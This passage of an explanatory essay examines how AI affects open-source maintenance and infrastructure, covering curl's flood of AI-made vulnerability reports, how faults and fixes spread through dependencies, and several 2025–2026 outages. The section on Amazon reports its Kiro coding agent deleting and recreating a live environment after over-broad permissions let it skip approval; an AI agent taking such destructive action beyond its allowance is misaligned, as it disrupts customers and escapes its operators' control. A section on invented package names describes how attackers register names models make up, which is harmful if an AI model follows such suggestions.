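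LWN reported that Stenberg had tried several other remedies before the payments ended. He added a form that asked whether the reporter had used AI, but people admitted it for three or four reports and then stopped. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked a little. When the payments ended, curl also moved its security reports from HackerOne, a website for handling them, to GitHub. The move turned out to be a mistake, and *curl security moves again* (Stenberg, 2026) announced a return to HackerOne from 1 March, without restoring the payments.

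In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that the invented reports had been practically gone since the spring. Curl had received hundreds of vulnerability reports in the preceding few months, all made with some help from AI. They were typically accurate but far too long. It's hard to say how much of the improvement came from ending the payments and how much from better models, since both happened at about the same time.

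Accurate reports have turned out to be more work than fake ones. *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that by May they were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, more than one a day. For each one, somebody has to check the claim and decide how serious it is. If it is real, they also have to write a fix, find out when the fault entered the code, and explain it to the public. This takes hours to days per report, according to Stenberg's slides, and most of that time goes on understanding the problem, because the fix is usually quick. He was spending nearly all his working days on reports, and his wife had begun to worry about his hours.

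In the newsletter of 5 June 2026, Stenberg said he had apologised to contributors because security reports had kept him from reviewing their changes. The team then refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) writes that the maintainers felt relieved within days and went back to reviewing new features and improving the documentation. He knew of no harm from the pause, but thought it was too early to be sure. He had promised to keep helping paying customers during the break and had wondered whether worried companies would sign up for support, but none did.

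The pressure returned in October, when around ten vulnerability reports a day arrived for a time, and *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) described all the key maintainers as strained and overloaded. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report all but the most serious vulnerabilities publicly, so that anyone can help assess them. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers a little more time to exploit the smaller flaws and that each report still takes as much work, but he hopes more people will share that work.

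### Forty-five reports and five vulnerabilities

One batch of reports shows what that judging involves. Early on 5 November, a scanner run by Anthropic sent curl 45 findings that it classed as security vulnerabilities, along with 23 ordinary bugs. The maintainers examined the 45 over the following days, and Stenberg (2026) gave the results in *curl on OSS-Scanner*:

| Maintainers' verdict | Findings |
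|---|---|
| Real vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

In 41 of 45 cases, the scanner found something that needed fixing, which is impressive for code audited as heavily as curl. It was much less accurate about how serious the problems were. Many involved combinations of options that real users are unlikely to try. The curl project had also recently narrowed its definition of a vulnerability, which accounts for some of the disagreement.

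The completely wrong finding is the most relevant one for the loss of understanding. The scanner had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have replaced correct code with code that had the vulnerability it warned about. The maintainers noticed because they knew how that part of curl was supposed to work. Maintainers who had only the report to go on might well have accepted the patch.

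In September, the same scanner also found a flaw that the maintainers had missed, one of curl's worst in a long time. In rare circumstances, the flaw could let a malicious server take over a program that was uploading data to it. The curl team knew the code and could confirm the flaw within hours. They brought the next release forward by two weeks and shipped the fix in mid-October.

It's unclear how typical curl is, because it is unusually well known. An obscure library may get fewer reports but also have nobody to read them. The maintainers of the Linux kernel's networking code also describe themselves as overwhelmed. Stenberg, who belongs to a few other projects' security teams, saw no real slowdown in the reports those projects received while curl was taking its break.

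### Where new maintainers come from

AI could also reduce the number of people who might take over. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, a January 2026 economics paper by Miklós Koren and colleagues, models what happens when programmers let an agent choose and assemble open-source packages for them. These programmers no longer read a package's documentation, report its bugs or otherwise deal with its maintainers. Many maintainers earn their living or reputation from that contact, so fewer find it worthwhile to share their work, and the quality of available packages falls even though software has become cheaper to write. This result is theoretical and depends on how maintainers get paid. Many maintainers also started out by reporting a bug and then fixing one, so a decline in this contact would also weaken the fourth premise.

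At curl, by contrast, more people had contributed code in 2026 than in any earlier year, with many more first-time authors, according to the newsletter of 5 December 2026. Stenberg puts this down largely to AI giving people the help and confidence they need. Of the 43 people with code in the September release, 29 were new.

That shows AI can bring people in, but it doesn't refute the model, because one famous project can attract volunteers while thousands of others lose them, and the number of authors doesn't measure maintainers' income. It's also unclear how many of the new contributors will come to understand curl. Stenberg found the quality of AI-aided changes uneven, and in October the project limited everyone to two open pull requests at a time. The core team still reviews and approves every change by hand, so somebody has read the new contributors' work, unlike D's in the ten-file project.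 But the reading falls to the established maintainers, whose number hasn't grown nearly as much as the number of authors.

Joshua Rogers, one of the newer contributors, may be an exception. He works for Aisle, a security company that uses AI to search for flaws, and by the newsletter of 25 September he had become curl's fourth most frequent commit author of 2026. That month, Aisle reported 160 non-security bugs to curl, explaining them well and often including patches. Rogers has presumably learned a great deal about curl from this work. If many people come into open source this way, AI could help produce new maintainers as well as exhaust existing ones.

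AI also helps the existing maintainers directly. The curl project uses AI tools to analyse its code and to comment on proposed changes before a person approves them. Reports now often include a working demonstration of the fault, which used to be a difficult part of the reporter's job. Some of the patches from Anthropic's scanner were almost exactly what curl needed, though more often a maintainer had to read the long report and write the fix. This help probably lets one person look after more code than before, but curl's workload has also grown. The December release came with 19 vulnerabilities to document, and the team had to copy 43 fixes into three older versions that it still supports. Stenberg does not suggest in any of his accounts from 2026 that AI has reduced the team's total work.

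The extra load may not last. Many of these flaws had been in the code for years, and there must be a limit to how many are left, although every release adds new code. In October, Stenberg expected no decrease for at least several months.

### If the experts leave

Curl has no plan for replacing Stenberg, and he is against having one. In *30 years of Internet transfers with curl*, Stenberg (2026) explains that the project documents everything instead, so that if a truck ran him over, other people could work it out and continue. "You don't need me," he adds. The developers whom Avelino and colleagues surveyed also trusted documentation most to protect against losing key people. Naur would have objected that documents can't convey the theory of a program. Curl doesn't test this disagreement well, because Stenberg's five colleagues on the core team, who have between five and twenty-two years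 of experience with the code, would still be there without him.

In the autumn of 2026, outsiders began using AI to rewrite curl in Rust. One project reportedly cost $8,600. In a little over three weeks, its agents turned 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust. Stenberg was fascinated but not worried. He pointed out that the agents had thousands of tests and excellent documentation to work from, and that writing the code once was never the hard part. While the agents worked, curl's own developers merged more than 300 commits, including about 200 bug fixes that the new version lacks.

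The rewrite suggests that good documentation and tests now preserve much more of a program than Naur expected, since agents could reproduce most of what curl does without asking anyone on the team. Maintaining the program is harder, because whoever takes on the Rust version will get their own batches of 45 reports and have to work out which five are real, in code that is nearly twice as long as the original and that possibly nobody has read.

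## How a fault in shared code spreads to the software built on it

The fifth premise, that faults spread through dependencies, has the best evidence of the six because it came true several times before AI wrote much code. How repairs spread matters more to the argument about understanding. Repairs mostly follow the same route as the faults, and many of the steps require someone to act. Suppose that curl's maintainers pick the five real vulnerabilities out of a batch of 45 reports and fix them the same evening. Curl's users are no safer yet, because the project still has to publish a release, and then distributions, device makers and companies have to install it in billions of places.

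### A few packages under most of the others

The packages in a registry form a network in which each package points to the ones it needs. Most packages are needed by few or no others, but a small number support a huge part of the network once indirect dependencies are counted. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) mapped npm, the main registry for JavaScript. Anyone who installed an average package was also trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. Some popular packages each had more than 100,000 others depending on them, directly or indirectly.

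Security flaws spread just as unevenly through Maven Central, the main registry for Java, where a few reach very many packages and most reach hardly any. Wetter and Ringland (2021), of Google's Open Source Insights team, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Apache Log4j Vulnerability* that published flaws there affected 2% of all packages on average, while the median flaw affected less than 0.1%.

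These counts overstate the danger by including programs that contain a faulty library without ever calling the faulty part. But they cover only packages in the registry, so they leave out the private applications that banks and airlines build on those packages.

### A missing package, a shared flaw and a bad update

In March 2016, the programmer Azer Koçulu withdrew all of his packages, more than 250, from npm after a dispute with the company over the name of one. Among them was left-pad, eleven lines of code that add characters to the start of a piece of text. Popular development tools depended on it indirectly, so developers around the world suddenly couldn't build their programs. Programs that were already running kept working because they had their own copies. Another developer published an identical package within ten minutes, but its new version number meant it didn't help the many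 packages that required the exact old version. npm restored the original and later restricted withdrawals, which makes a repeat much less likely.

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a library that Java programs use to keep a log of what they do. From 2013, Log4j treated certain text in a log message as an instruction to look something up, and the lookup could fetch code from another server and run it. Programs often log what users type, so an attacker could take over a server by typing one line into a form or chat box. Affected programs worked normally. Many companies first had to find out whether they had Log4j, since it was often inside a product they had bought.

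CrowdStrike sells security software that runs inside the Windows kernel. On 19 July 2024 it sent customers a routine configuration file that made the software read a 21st value from a list of 20, and Windows crashed. The faulty code had been on the machines for months without doing harm because earlier files hadn't used the 21st value. Programmers call this kind of fault a latent defect. CrowdStrike soon withdrew the file, but many crashed computers couldn't stay on long enough to download the correction, so people had to delete the file by hand on each machine.

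| | left-pad | Log4Shell | CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Hundreds of failed builds a minute | Up to 35,863 Java packages | About 8.5 million Windows computers |
| Time until the source was fixed | About 2.5 hours | Just over two weeks from the first private report | 78 minutes |
| How far the repair had reached | Everyone, as soon as npm restored the package | About one in seven affected packages a week after the flaw became public | About 99% of machines after ten days |

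Wetter and Ringland's first count of packages affected by Log4Shell included some that did not use the vulnerable part of Log4j. When they counted only packages that did, the total fell to about 17,000, or 4% of Maven Central. For more than 80% of the packages in the first count, the flaw was more than one level down in the chain of dependencies, and for some it was nine levels down. A US government review board predicted in 2022 that vulnerable copies of Log4j would remain in use for a decade or longer.

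In each case, the people responsible for the faulty part repaired it fairly quickly once they knew about it, although Log4j's first fix was incomplete and several more releases were needed that month. If nobody had understood the code, the times in the second row would have been longer. The third row depends on thousands of other people, most of whom had never looked at the faulty code.

### PHP2Shell

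PHP, a programming language with its own runtime, runs more than 70% of all websites by some estimates (Krazit, 2026, *How the security community found the PHP flaws*). On 21 October 2026 the PHP project fixed two flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, that let an attacker without an account run code on a web server. The flaws were in the runtime, so a site was exposed even if its own code was secure (The Hacker News, 2026, *PHP Issues Emergency Patches for Two Critical PHP2Shell RCE Flaws*). On some Apache servers, an attack would work before any of the site's code had run.

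The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains one of the flaws. PHP limits how much memory each visitor's request can use. If a request hit the limit while PHP was preparing certain internal data, PHP could leave that data unfinished and later treat it as complete, which corrupted its memory. An attacker who controlled the timing and the contents could use this corruption to run their own code.

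The flaws were more than a decade old, so AI didn't write them. People had come close to finding them several times. Calif's *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities*, the account by the security researchers who reported the flaws, starts in 2004, when Stefan Esser discovered a related attack that used the memory limit. In 2020 someone reported to the PHP project that certain long variables could exhaust the memory and leave temporary files behind, but the report had little effect. Professional auditors found the same problem again in 2024 but didn't prove that an attacker could use it, so it stayed unfixed.

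Calif began its own audit at the end of July 2026, through a programme in which OpenAI gives security researchers and open-source projects access to its models. Within days, after "asking the right questions related to Stefan's earlier findings", the researchers had their first working attack on WordPress, a widely used program for running websites. They later found more reliable ones. According to OpenAI's statement on the case, *Patch the Planet*, they used GPT-5.6 Sol.

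This case only partly supports the argument about lost understanding. The code was public and experts had examined the problem, but for years nobody saw what it meant, which supports the idea that understanding is hard to recover from code. Then a few people with an AI model recovered it in days. Their knowledge of a 22-year-old attack seems to have mattered, because Calif writes that every lab had already run extensive AI-assisted audits of PHP without finding these flaws. But there must have been another way to find them, since the security company Wiz found both independently.

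### How the PHP fix reached websites

Calif found the first attack in a few days, but the fix came out more than two months later. According to the PHP Foundation, a shortage of specialists and a habit of deciding by consensus had slowed work on one of the flaws for months (EconoTimes, *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak*, 2026). A week before the release, Daubois wrote in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (2026) that PHP's core security depends on a small group of volunteers and contractors. During those months, the companies involved also prepared the largest web hosts to protect their customers before attackers learned the details.

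The identifiers of the flaws leaked on 20 October, and the PHP project brought its release forward. Most websites don't get PHP directly from the project, so other people had to pass the fix on. A volunteer, Ondřej Surý, prepared installable packages, according to EconoTimes' *PHP's Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026). According to Redmond's *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (2026), the team behind Laravel, a popular framework for building PHP sites, planned to put the new versions into the standard system images on its hosting platforms. Many site owners took their sites offline before the release as a precaution.

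Attackers first tried to exploit the flaws on 17 October, slightly before the fix was released, and mass activity began shortly after the release, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. But the wave of break-ins that many people expected didn't follow. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, credits the early work with the large hosts, and also luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. The security commentator Adrian Sanabria wrote in the second week that none of the publicly available attack programs seemed to work and that he had seen no evidence of a breach.

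The last part of the repair was much slower. Nine days after the release, Whittaker wrote that a lot of the internet was still vulnerable and that patching would probably go on for some time. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*, an hourly count of PHP servers visible online, notes that versions 8.1 and older get no official fix. Owners of servers running those versions have to move to a newer one, which can mean having someone who knows a site's own code well enough change it. PHP is also inside old home routers, storage devices and office equipment that may never get an update, though Sanabria considers these low-risk as long as they can't be reached from untrusted networks.

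The October fix was also incomplete. On 19 November, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported another seven critical fixes. One of them dealt with what the October fix had missed, so everyone who had updated in October had to update again.

WordPress could get a fix to its users more easily that summer. On 17 July it fixed a pair of flaws that together also let attackers without an account run code, and its release notes mention forced automatic updates, according to Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026). A project that can install a fix on its users' sites doesn't have to wait for packagers, hosts or owners. But automatic updates also carried CrowdStrike's file to millions of computers before anyone could stop it. Sending each update to a small share of machines first reduces that risk, but it leaves the rest exposed to known flaws for a little longer.

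### When a library has nobody to release a fix

An invented example shows how quickly gaps in a chain of maintainers add up. Suppose that a base package has a serious flaw and its maintainers have already released a fix. Twenty libraries use the package, and 50 separate applications use each library, so there are 1,000 applications in all. An application can take the fix only after its library has released a version that includes it. If 14 of the 20 libraries (70%) have someone who can do this within a week, then:

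14 libraries × 50 applications = 700 applications can update

6 libraries × 50 applications = 300 applications have to wait

The 300 may have excellent engineers, but they can't update because they depend on a library that nobody is maintaining. If there are two libraries between the base package and each application, and each library has a 70% chance of having a maintainer available, both will have one in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases. Only about 490 of the 1,000 applications can then update within the week.

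A loss of understanding would lower the 70%, and the effect grows with the length of the chain:

| Libraries in the path | Applications that can update if 70% of libraries can release a fix | If 60% can |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 600 |
| 2 | 490 | 360 |
| 3 | 343 | 216 |

With one library in the path, the drop from 70% to 60% prevents a seventh of the applications that could have updated from doing so, and with three libraries it prevents more than a third. Lost understanding is therefore more serious in shared code than in a single company's application, where a slow repair delays only that company and its customers.

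The multiplication assumes that each library's chance of having someone available is independent of the others'. In practice, the same people often look after several related libraries. With two libraries in the path, 70% of applications could still update if the libraries with no one available fell on the same paths as often as possible, but only 40% could if they overlapped as little as possible.

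The example also leaves out some ways round a missing maintainer. Many libraries accept any compatible version of the package they depend on, so an application can often pick up the fix without waiting for the library's maintainer. Most package managers, the programs that install dependencies, also let developers override a library's choice of version. And releasing an update often takes no deep knowledge, since it may mean changing one version number and running the tests. Understanding matters when the fix changes how the base package behaves. Somebody then has to work out whether the library relied on the old behaviour, and if the tests don't cover it, they have to know or study the code. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, so the effect of lost understanding could be much smaller than in the table.

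### Package names that AI makes up

AI adds at least one new way for malicious code to enter the network of shared packages. When writing code, language models sometimes use packages that don't exist. An attacker can find out which names models tend to make up and publish a malicious package under one of them. A developer who follows a model's suggestion to use that name then installs the attacker's package.

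In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code. Of the packages the models recommended, 19.7% did not exist. The average was about 5% for commercial models and almost 22% for open ones. The researchers then repeated 500 of the prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. In 43% of cases, the same name came back every time, so an attacker could predict which name to register.

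The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones probably make up far fewer package names. An agent can also check that a package exists before installing it, but that doesn't help once an attacker has registered the made-up name. To test whether anyone would install such a package, the security researcher Bar Lanyado registered an empty one under a name that models kept suggesting. It had more than 30,000 downloads in three months, though some of those probably came from automated systems that copy whole registries.

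Studies have measured both the invented package names and their repetition, and people do seem to install such packages. It is still conjecture that one could get into widely used infrastructure software, where maintainers tend to examine any new dependency closely. A project would lose that protection if its maintainers merged an agent's work without reading it.

### The same mistake in many codebases

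Log4Shell was widespread because thousands of programs contained the same library. If developers everywhere ask the same few models for code, similar mistakes could appear in thousands of programs that share no library. The repeated package names show that one model makes the same mistake repeatedly. They are weaker evidence that different models make the same mistakes, since most of the invented names were each produced by only one of the 16 models.

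*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that different models often make the same mistakes. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The overlap was greater among larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. But the questions were mostly multiple-choice, with only a few possible wrong answers, so the result may not carry over to programs, which can go wrong in many more ways.

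The closest evidence from real repositories comes from Liu and colleagues, who often found careless error handling in AI-marked commits but had no human-written commits to compare them with. So it's plausible that AI spreads particular mistakes more widely than people did, but nobody has shown this for security flaws in infrastructure software.

If a model wrote the same mistake into a thousand programs, the repair would be harder to organise than it was for Log4Shell. Companies can search for a flaw in a library by its name and affected versions, but the model's mistake would have neither, so each owner would have to find it separately. AI tools might be good at this search, because they can recognise the same error in differently written code.

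AI models are good at finding flaws. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes the programme it ran with OpenAI that later led to the PHP discovery. In the first week, engineers working with OpenAI's models found hundreds of bugs and opened 64 pull requests across 19 projects. Each real fix makes the shared code safer, but it has to pass down the same chain of libraries, packagers and hosts. If releases come faster than people further down can install them, more systems will run with flaws that are already public. That is a reasonable worry after PHP's two rounds of critical fixes in a month, but showing that users are falling behind would require figures on how quickly they install updates.

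### Private copies

AI can also remove dependencies. A developer who needs the eleven lines of left-pad can have a model write them into the program in seconds instead of installing the package. Nobody can then withdraw the code or slip something malicious into its next version, and the developer has one fewer maintainer to wait for.

The drawback is that each program now has its own version of the code, so no central fix will reach it. Suppose a thousand companies each have an AI write a function that unpacks compressed files, and 50 of the functions let a malicious file overwrite other files on the server. If the companies had used a shared library with this flaw, all thousand would have been exposed until they updated, but one report and one release could have fixed it. With separate versions, only 50 are exposed and an attacker would have more trouble finding them, but each of the 50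 has to discover the flaw itself, in code that perhaps nobody there has read.

Software contained private copies of code before models wrote any of it. Bun's users, for example, get a fix for its built-in SQLite only when the Bun team includes it in a release. The team knows where its copy came from and can follow what the SQLite project publishes, but there is no original project to follow for a function that a model wrote from scratch.

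Nobody seems to have measured how far developers are replacing packages with private copies. For something like left-pad, a private copy is probably better, because little can go wrong and anyone can understand it in a minute. For encryption or reading untrusted files, a shared library maintained by a few people who know it well is much safer, even if they take two months to agree on a fix.

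## What recent outages show about lost understanding

The six-premise argument ends in a widespread failure that is slow to repair because people first have to work out what the code does. Several outages between December 2025 and November 2026 look like possible examples. To tell whether one really is, somebody has to answer three questions:

1. Did AI-written code or an AI tool cause the outage?
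2. Did the repair take longer because nobody understood the system?
3. Would the outage have happened anyway?

An outage supports the whole argument only if the answers are yes, yes and no. Many will support only part of it. An agent might delete a database that its owners know thoroughly and can restore within an hour. A team might need a day to repair a program because the person who wrote it has retired.

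AI can cause an outage by writing code that fails later, changing a running system directly, or giving an engineer bad advice. The argument about lost understanding is mainly about the code. An agent's mistaken change to a running system is more like an operator's mistake, which companies usually prevent by restricting what the operator can do. Bad advice is relevant when an engineer follows it because nobody involved knows enough to reject it.

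### The agent that deleted an environment

In mid-December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, was down for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a live system, and that Kiro had chosen to delete and recreate the system's environment. Customers in one AWS region in mainland China could not use the tool that shows their spending.

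Amazon called this user error. It said the engineer had broader permissions than intended, which let Kiro act without the approval it normally requests. It also said any other tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same disruption.

These accounts are compatible, since an AI tool took the action and a permissions mistake allowed it. So the answer to the first question is yes, although no AI-written code seems to have failed. Amazon's answer to the third question is less convincing. An engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, but one who knew that customers were using it probably wouldn't have.

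The 13 hours don't settle the second question, because rebuilding a deleted environment can take hours even for people who know it well, and Amazon doesn't appear to have published a timeline of the repair. The disruption was also small. The incident is better evidence of the risks of giving agents access to live systems than of widespread failures in code that nobody understands.

### Two accounts of Amazon's shop

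Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026, according to the Financial Times. In one of them, shoppers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 22,000 people complained to Downdetector, a site that tracks outages, and that Amazon blamed "a software code deployment" at the time.

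The company discussed the incidents at a meeting on 10 March. The Financial Times saw two versions of a document prepared for it. The first listed AI-assisted changes among the causes of a series of incidents, but someone removed the reference before the meeting, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. Amazon disputes much of this:

| | Internal documents, as the press reported them | Amazon's public account |
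|---|---|---|
| AI's part in the incidents | "Gen-AI assisted changes" were one factor in a trend of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, with a "high blast radius" | One incident involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code |
| The meeting | A mandatory "deep dive" into the outages | A routine weekly review |
| Approval by senior engineers | Required for AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers | Not required |

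"Blast radius" is engineers' slang for how much else a failure affects. The disagreement could be partly about wording. If an engineer asks an agent for advice and then makes the change by hand, the change is AI-assisted but the code isn't AI-written. The accounts may also cover different periods, because the document went back to the previous summer or autumn, while Amazon was describing the incidents it discussed at the meeting.

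The number of incidents is still unexplained. A trend suggests that AI tools played a part in several, while Amazon admits to one. Whoever removed the reference may have been correcting a mistake or hiding an embarrassment, and outsiders can't tell which. Roytburg quotes CNBC's reporting that Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge of the shop's infrastructure, wrote in an internal note that the company hadn't fully established safeguards for generative AI. This suggests that he took AI's role seriously, but not that AI caused any particular outage.

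### Advice from an outdated page

In the one incident where Amazon accepts that AI tools were involved, an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki". If that account is correct, the incident is a good example of what Storey calls intent debt, though the term mostly brings to mind records that nobody wrote. An outdated record can do more harm than a missing one, because someone who finds no record at least knows to ask.

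Suppose the invented cloud company has a wiki page that says a network switch restarts in 5 seconds, but the page predates the company's current switches. An engineer asks an agent how far the company can shorten its 30-second wait. The agent finds the page and recommends 10 seconds. The page doesn't mention the wait, so anyone checking the advice against it has to reconstruct the agent's reasoning. The engineer may never open the page or notice how old it is. The company adopts the shorter wait, and the next time a switch takes 20 seconds to restart, the system starts replacing healthy servers.

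People followed outdated documentation long before AI, so Amazon's incident could have happened without an agent. But an engineer who had to find the page alone might have noticed its date, or asked a colleague who knew it was wrong. The incident is therefore a plausible example of the harm Storey warns about when people ask an AI system instead of colleagues. Amazon hasn't said whether anyone nearby knew the right answer, which would have made the case clearer.

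Amazon may have had fewer people to ask about its systems after it laid off about 14,000 corporate workers in October 2025, mostly middle managers, and another 16,000 in January 2026. No public evidence connects the layoffs to the outages. If they contributed, Amazon lost understanding because people left, and that would have happened whether people or AI had written the code.

No published account of the six-hour outage describes how engineers spent that time, so the second question can't be answered for Amazon's shop either. According to Amazon, the retail incidents did not involve AWS, which makes them less relevant to infrastructure software in the strict sense. Little other software depends on an online shop, even though the shop itself uses shared software.

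### A defect that waited since July

The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026 fits the argument much more closely. Exchange Online, the email service behind Outlook, became unreachable for most of its users, and parts of Teams and many other Microsoft services also failed. The disruption lasted from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day, according to *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (365Fanatic, 2026), a consultancy's summary of the final incident report. At a theme-park hotel in Germany, the outage blocked warnings about chlorine and 15 guests were injured, according to *Microsoft outage blocks chlorine warnings, sending hotel guests to hospital* (Okunytė, 2026).

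Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (EX1550543, 20 November 2026) attributes the outage to a latent defect in Windows that was present only in the configuration Exchange Online uses. The defect arrived in July with an update to the gateway servers, which route users' connections to the right service. The update was meant to fix an earlier problem. Microsoft installed it gradually around the world, and it ran for more than three months without trouble, according to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), which quotes the preliminary report of 15 November.

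The defect involved locks, which let one process at a time use a shared resource, such as a table in memory, while the others wait. After the July update, processes on a busy server could wait so long for the same lock that the server ran out of processing power and memory. The problem was worst on the newest and most powerful servers, which have more processor cores and so run more processes at once. Microsoft had run its load tests on older machines with fewer cores, where updates usually cause trouble first.

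By the final report's account, three conditions together set the defect off:

- Planned maintenance had taken some gateway servers out of service.
- Traffic from Teams had moved to the gateways that Exchange Online uses.
- North American traffic was at its daily peak.

Microsoft considers this combination normal, and it would have caused no disruption without the defect. When some servers stopped responding, automatic systems sent their traffic to healthy ones, which then hit the same defect. In under two hours, more than 80% of the gateway servers were unresponsive. The company divides its infrastructure into separate units, which should have contained the failure, but a different fault let it spread from region to region.

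The failure was hard to stop because each server that went down increased the load on the rest. If a service loses 14% of its servers, roughly the reduction in capacity given in the preliminary report, each remaining server carries about 16% more traffic. If it loses 80%, each carries five times its usual load. Any server that engineers restarted therefore faced far more traffic than it could handle, plus the requests that had built up, and failed again.

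### Where the 24 hours went

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 November, about 01:00 | Teams traffic moves to the Exchange Online gateways, and single servers later begin to fail in some regions |
| 16:20 | Engineers get a high-priority alert about Exchange Online |
| By 19:20 | They work out that each server is overloaded because many others are down, not because users are sending more traffic |
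| By 22:00 | Restarting servers, bypassing suspect components and changing settings on some machines have all failed |
| 13 November, about 07:30 | They begin to roll out a fix |
| 16:10 | The disruption ends |

The first and fifth times come from The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026). The rollout of the fix began about 15 hours after the alert, and service was back nearly nine hours later. A lack of understanding would mostly have lengthened the time before the rollout, but some of that time was needed to write the fix.

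Engineers tried undoing the latest changes, as they normally would, but this had no effect because the defect was months old. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive responsible for workplace software, said the company's usual ways of reversing a change couldn't quickly remove the defect. Engineers eventually wrote an update that made the affected part of Windows work as it had before July. The hard part was finding which change to reverse, and the solution was fairly simple after that.

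Internal memos blame shortcomings in the company's engineering systems and crisis response, according to Reuters' *Microsoft declares ‘Code Red’ after historic outage, internal memos show* (2026). Landymore (2026), relaying the same reporting in *Microsoft Declares “Code Red” After Disastrous Outage*, writes that engineers exchanged over 11,000 messages in 11 separate chats during the search, and that the diagnostic data they needed was spread over several internal systems. Amanda Silver, a vice president, compared the situation to a "fog of war".

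This is evidence that people struggled to understand the failure, which is different from not understanding the code. An engineer who knew every line of the gateway software could still not know which servers had failed first if the measurements were in a system that nobody had opened. It's also possible that one person who remembered the July fix could have recognised the symptoms in minutes but wasn't in any of the 11 chats. Answering the second question requires knowing who wrote and reviewed the fix, and when somebody first contacted them.

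The outage does suggest that AI could slow repairs even if people understood every change. When a defect stays hidden for four months, engineers may have to search four months of changes to find it. If AI triples the number of changes, they have three times as many possible causes to rule out. Better records and search tools would help, and Microsoft plans to use more AI agents for diagnosis.

### What Microsoft said about AI

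On 13 November, Microsoft said the cause was "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI / agents", as Millward (2026) reports in *Microsoft 365 Outage*. The clearer meaning of this statement is that no agent took an action that set off the outage, though many readers will have taken it to mean that AI had nothing to do with it. Microsoft doesn't appear to have said who or what wrote the July fix, or whether anyone used AI to write or review it.

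The statement also came two days before the preliminary report, while the company was still working out what had happened. The statement described the origin as "an earlier network capacity upgrade", while the later reports describe an update that fixed a previous problem. The preliminary report attributed the missing server capacity to an unrelated issue, but the final one attributed it to planned maintenance. Accounts of an outage often change as engineers learn more, so these differences don't suggest dishonesty, but they are a reason not to treat an early denial as a finding about the code.

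For Microsoft, the answer to the first question is unknown. The outage could easily have happened without AI. People wrote plenty of latent defects before AI wrote much code, including the one behind the CrowdStrike crashes, and people also make the mistake of testing on the wrong hardware. An AI system may have written the July fix without anyone examining its locking closely, or a careful engineer may have written it and had two colleagues review it. Everything Microsoft has said about the cause is consistent with both possibilities.

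At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on 13 November, hours after Microsoft's disruption ended, the US air traffic system also had trouble. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) held flights on the ground across the country as a precaution because of what its *Nationwide Ground Stop* calls "a technical problem". If old equipment failed during a network upgrade, AI-written code had no part in it, though the agency could still have had too few people who knew the equipment. The timing of two serious failures in two days is not alone evidence of a common cause.

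### The survey behind "four in five"

Individual cases can't show how common AI-related outages are, but surveys seem able to. In one published in October 2026, 81% of engineering leaders said their organisation had had "a production incident or service outage" linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *AI code causes real world production outages*).

The survey came from Undo, which sells debugging tools and benefits if customers worry about bugs. In July and August 2026, it questioned 300 senior engineering leaders at large British and American companies that develop critical software on complex codebases. These companies are relevant to infrastructure but aren't typical of software companies in general. Senior leaders may also know about an incident only from someone else's summary.

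The figure is often shortened to "four in five companies had an outage because of AI code", which claims more than the question covered. A production incident can be as minor as a slow page that a few customers notice. The question covered the use of AI tools, so bad advice from an agent would count even if no AI-written code was involved. "Linked to" is also weaker than "caused by".

Even if every answer was accurate, the 81% wouldn't show that AI-written code is riskier than other code. Imagine a company that has five incidents in six months, each caused by a single change. AI wrote 30% of its changes, and they are exactly as likely to fail as those that people wrote. The chance that at least one of the five incidents involves an AI-written change is:

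1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

So about 83% of such companies could truthfully report an incident linked to AI, even though AI had not made their software any less reliable. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the incidents are independent. But large companies with complex software often have more than five incidents in six months, and the result rises quickly with each additional incident. A useful survey would have to compare how often AI-written and human-written changes fail.

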